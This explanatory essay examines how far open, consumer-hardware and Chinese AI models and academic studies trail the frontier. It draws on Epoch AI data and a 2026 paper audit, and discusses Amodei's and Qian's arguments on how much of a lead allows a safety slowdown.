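In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a home computer with a single top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to specific benchmarks.

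One pair of models in Epoch AI's data illustrates both the estimate and the caution. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. The 29 July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, which runs on one such card, overtook o1 on the Intelligence Index after 236 days. OpenAI released GPT-5 nine days later.

| Measure | o1 | Qwen3 30B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 52 | 53 | 69 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 75% | 71% | 85% |
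| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 84% | 81% | 87% |
| LMArena (rating from users' votes) | 1,398 | 1,382 | 1,461 |

Qwen3 30B had passed o1 on the composite index, but it was still slightly behind on the other three measures. Someone who needed o1's skill at science questions would have had to wait longer than 236 days.

The table also shows how a follower can pass a fixed threshold without catching up. When o1 came out, the best model in the data that ran on a gaming card was Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 32, 20 points below o1. Eight months later, the top score among these small models had risen by 21 points and the frontier score by 17. The best small model had reached o1's level, but it was 16 points behind GPT-5.

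On a chart, the user's threshold is a horizontal line. The frontier crosses it first, and the follower does so after a delay equal to the lag. After that, a user whose needs don't change can ignore the gap, but it still matters to a company whose rivals use the best model every month, even if a model on the company's own computers can already do everything it needed last year.

Epoch AI's running list of findings on open models extends to the end of October 2026 but does not update the consumer-hardware estimate. The old range may still be roughly right, but the models have changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 90 times as many as Qwen3 30B, and will not fit on one gaming card. The general lag of about four months therefore far understates the wait for someone who wants to run a model at home.

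Falling prices can matter more than the hardware. UK AISI compared costs on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, which performed similarly on its narrow tests and was four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, which was five months older. A buyer willing to wait five months could thus get comparable results on those tasks for about a forty-fifth of the price. (The figures use advertised prices, and by then American labs were also selling cheaper models than Opus 4.5.)

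Users doing specialised work need a lag measured in their own field. On a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, Epoch AI found that the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open models trailed by about seven months. If the rise was steady, that lag corresponds to about 36 percentage points, so open models would have scored about 44% when the best model scored 80%.

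### How far academic studies trail the frontier

Researchers who test AI in medicine, law or education face a separate lag, because experiments and peer review take months and labs release better models in the meantime. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured this lag in papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used a language model to search the abstracts and found 18,574 papers that tested named models. For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best one available to the public at the time of the test.

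The median shortfall was 10.45 ECI points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The median paper therefore tested a model further behind the frontier than the best open model, which trailed by an average of eight points in 2026.

That figure depends on the date of testing, which most papers don't give. Where it was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median fell to 3.83 points when they assumed a year instead, and rose to 14.84 when they assumed no delay. Among the 746 papers that gave a date, the median was 3.52 points, so many researchers may have used fairly current models and published the results late. Readers can't see a paper until it comes out, so the 14.84-point figure is more relevant to them.

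Gringras and Salahshoor measured the lag in points rather than months because labs release strong and weak models at the same time. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, so measuring in months would make a study of Sonnet look as current as a study of Opus. Months can even rank models in the wrong order, since the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in their data is three months newer than GPT-4 but scores 12.63 points lower.

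They also had to decide how many points equal one generation. They compared four pairs of Claude and Gemini models, with the models in each pair from the same tier and one major generation apart. The differences ranged from 9.92 to 16.30 points and averaged about 12. By that measure, the median paper was almost a full generation behind, and the eight-point gap between open and closed models was two-thirds of a generation. Counting OpenAI's main releases instead would have put the same open models two or three generations behind.

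The shortfall of 10.45 ECI points can still be converted into months, but no single conversion fits every paper in the audit, because the papers span periods with different rates of progress. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six a year for models without reasoning. The shortfall is about nine months of progress at the faster rate and about 21 months at the slower one.

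This complicates the finding that the shortfall is growing by 4.07 points a year. A field that always tested year-old frontier models would have been six points behind at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one, even if its researchers worked no more slowly. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest other possible causes, including publication delays and the cost of access to models, but don't estimate how much each contributes. They also cite a study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues that measured the lag as the time from a model's release to a paper's publication. That study also found a growing lag, across 11,628 publications on language models in medicine, so faster progress at the frontier is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

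Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that a paper mentioning only "ChatGPT" had used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so some of the oldest models in the audit may be misidentified. Inferring the likely version from the date instead lowered the median shortfall to 9.01 points, so this choice doesn't change the result much.

The shortfall matters because just over half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at some diagnosis may be reading about GPT-4o, the most common main model in papers from early 2026. Newer models might fail too, but the audit didn't repeat any experiments to check. Neither unit captures how researchers used a model. Only 21% of the full texts on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on, and a strong model with that mode off can perform like a much older one.

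### How much of a lead a government can spend

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that labs should slow capability growth so that safety work can keep up. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they are. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

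He also says, in a passage that Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow by more, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

This treats the lag as a budget of months. Suppose US labs lead by L months and cut their pace to a fraction p of its old level, while Chinese labs continue as before. The lead then runs out after

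L / (1 − p) months,

by which time the US labs are L months behind their original schedule. With a seven-month lead, they could stop completely for seven months or work at half speed for 14. Either way they would gain seven months for safety work.

Epoch AI puts the average lag for Chinese models at seven months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. ChinaTalk's estimate of nine months, which allows for unreleased models, is also too short. Amodei wants democracies to make the lead as large as possible, partly through export controls, and governments to seek an agreement with China. If Chinese labs slowed down as well, the size of the lead would no longer limit how long other labs could slow down.

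His argument assumes that each month of slowdown shortens the lead by a month. That is too pessimistic if followers depend on the leaders' models and methods, since they would slow down too. The assumption could also be too optimistic if a government plans around an average. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag for Chinese models ranged from four to 14 months, and a government that slowed down for seven months when the true lead was four would end up three months behind.

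Qian, a GovAI researcher who studies Chinese AI, objects that nobody has said how large a lead is enough. People in Washington said that tighter export controls and measures against distillation would make the US more comfortable with slowing down, but no one had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead it would need to be. Qian argues that in practice the answer is always a larger lead, which makes "get ahead first" a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

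The disagreement is easier to see if the budget includes a minimum lead that a government wants to keep:

affordable delay = current lead − minimum lead.

Amodei's limit sets the minimum lead at zero, since democracies could slow down until China caught up. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), President Trump has opposed a slowdown and stressed the importance of keeping the American lead. That position puts the minimum close to the current lead, which leaves almost no room to slow down. If the minimum rises whenever the lead does, as Qian fears, export controls will never provide any time for safety.

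Qian thinks people keep raising the minimum because they fear China's other strengths, and asks whether each strength could change progress at the frontier during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but Qian argues that it lacks the advanced chips to turn more of that power into useful computing. Researchers returning to China also attract attention, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. These are good reasons not to add several months to the minimum for electricity or talent. The current lead is still uncertain, though, so it is reasonable to keep some margin.

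A minimum lead set in months would also correspond to a different capability gap as the frontier sped up or slowed down. A seven-month lead is 3.5 ECI points if the frontier advances six points a year, but about eight if it advances 14. A government that cares about what its rivals' models can do should therefore set the minimum in terms of capability, measured in the fields that worry it most.

Even then, it would have to explain what the extra capability is for. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the US needs to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military domination. No estimate of the lag, in any unit, is enough to answer those questions, because turning capability into power also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances.

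In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed laws including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He still rejected a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A speed limit applies to the growth rate, r, not to the lag. A regulator enforcing one would have to measure how fast capability was growing inside the labs, as METR did at Anthropic, because a lab could exceed the limit for months without changing its release dates or the published lag of its followers.
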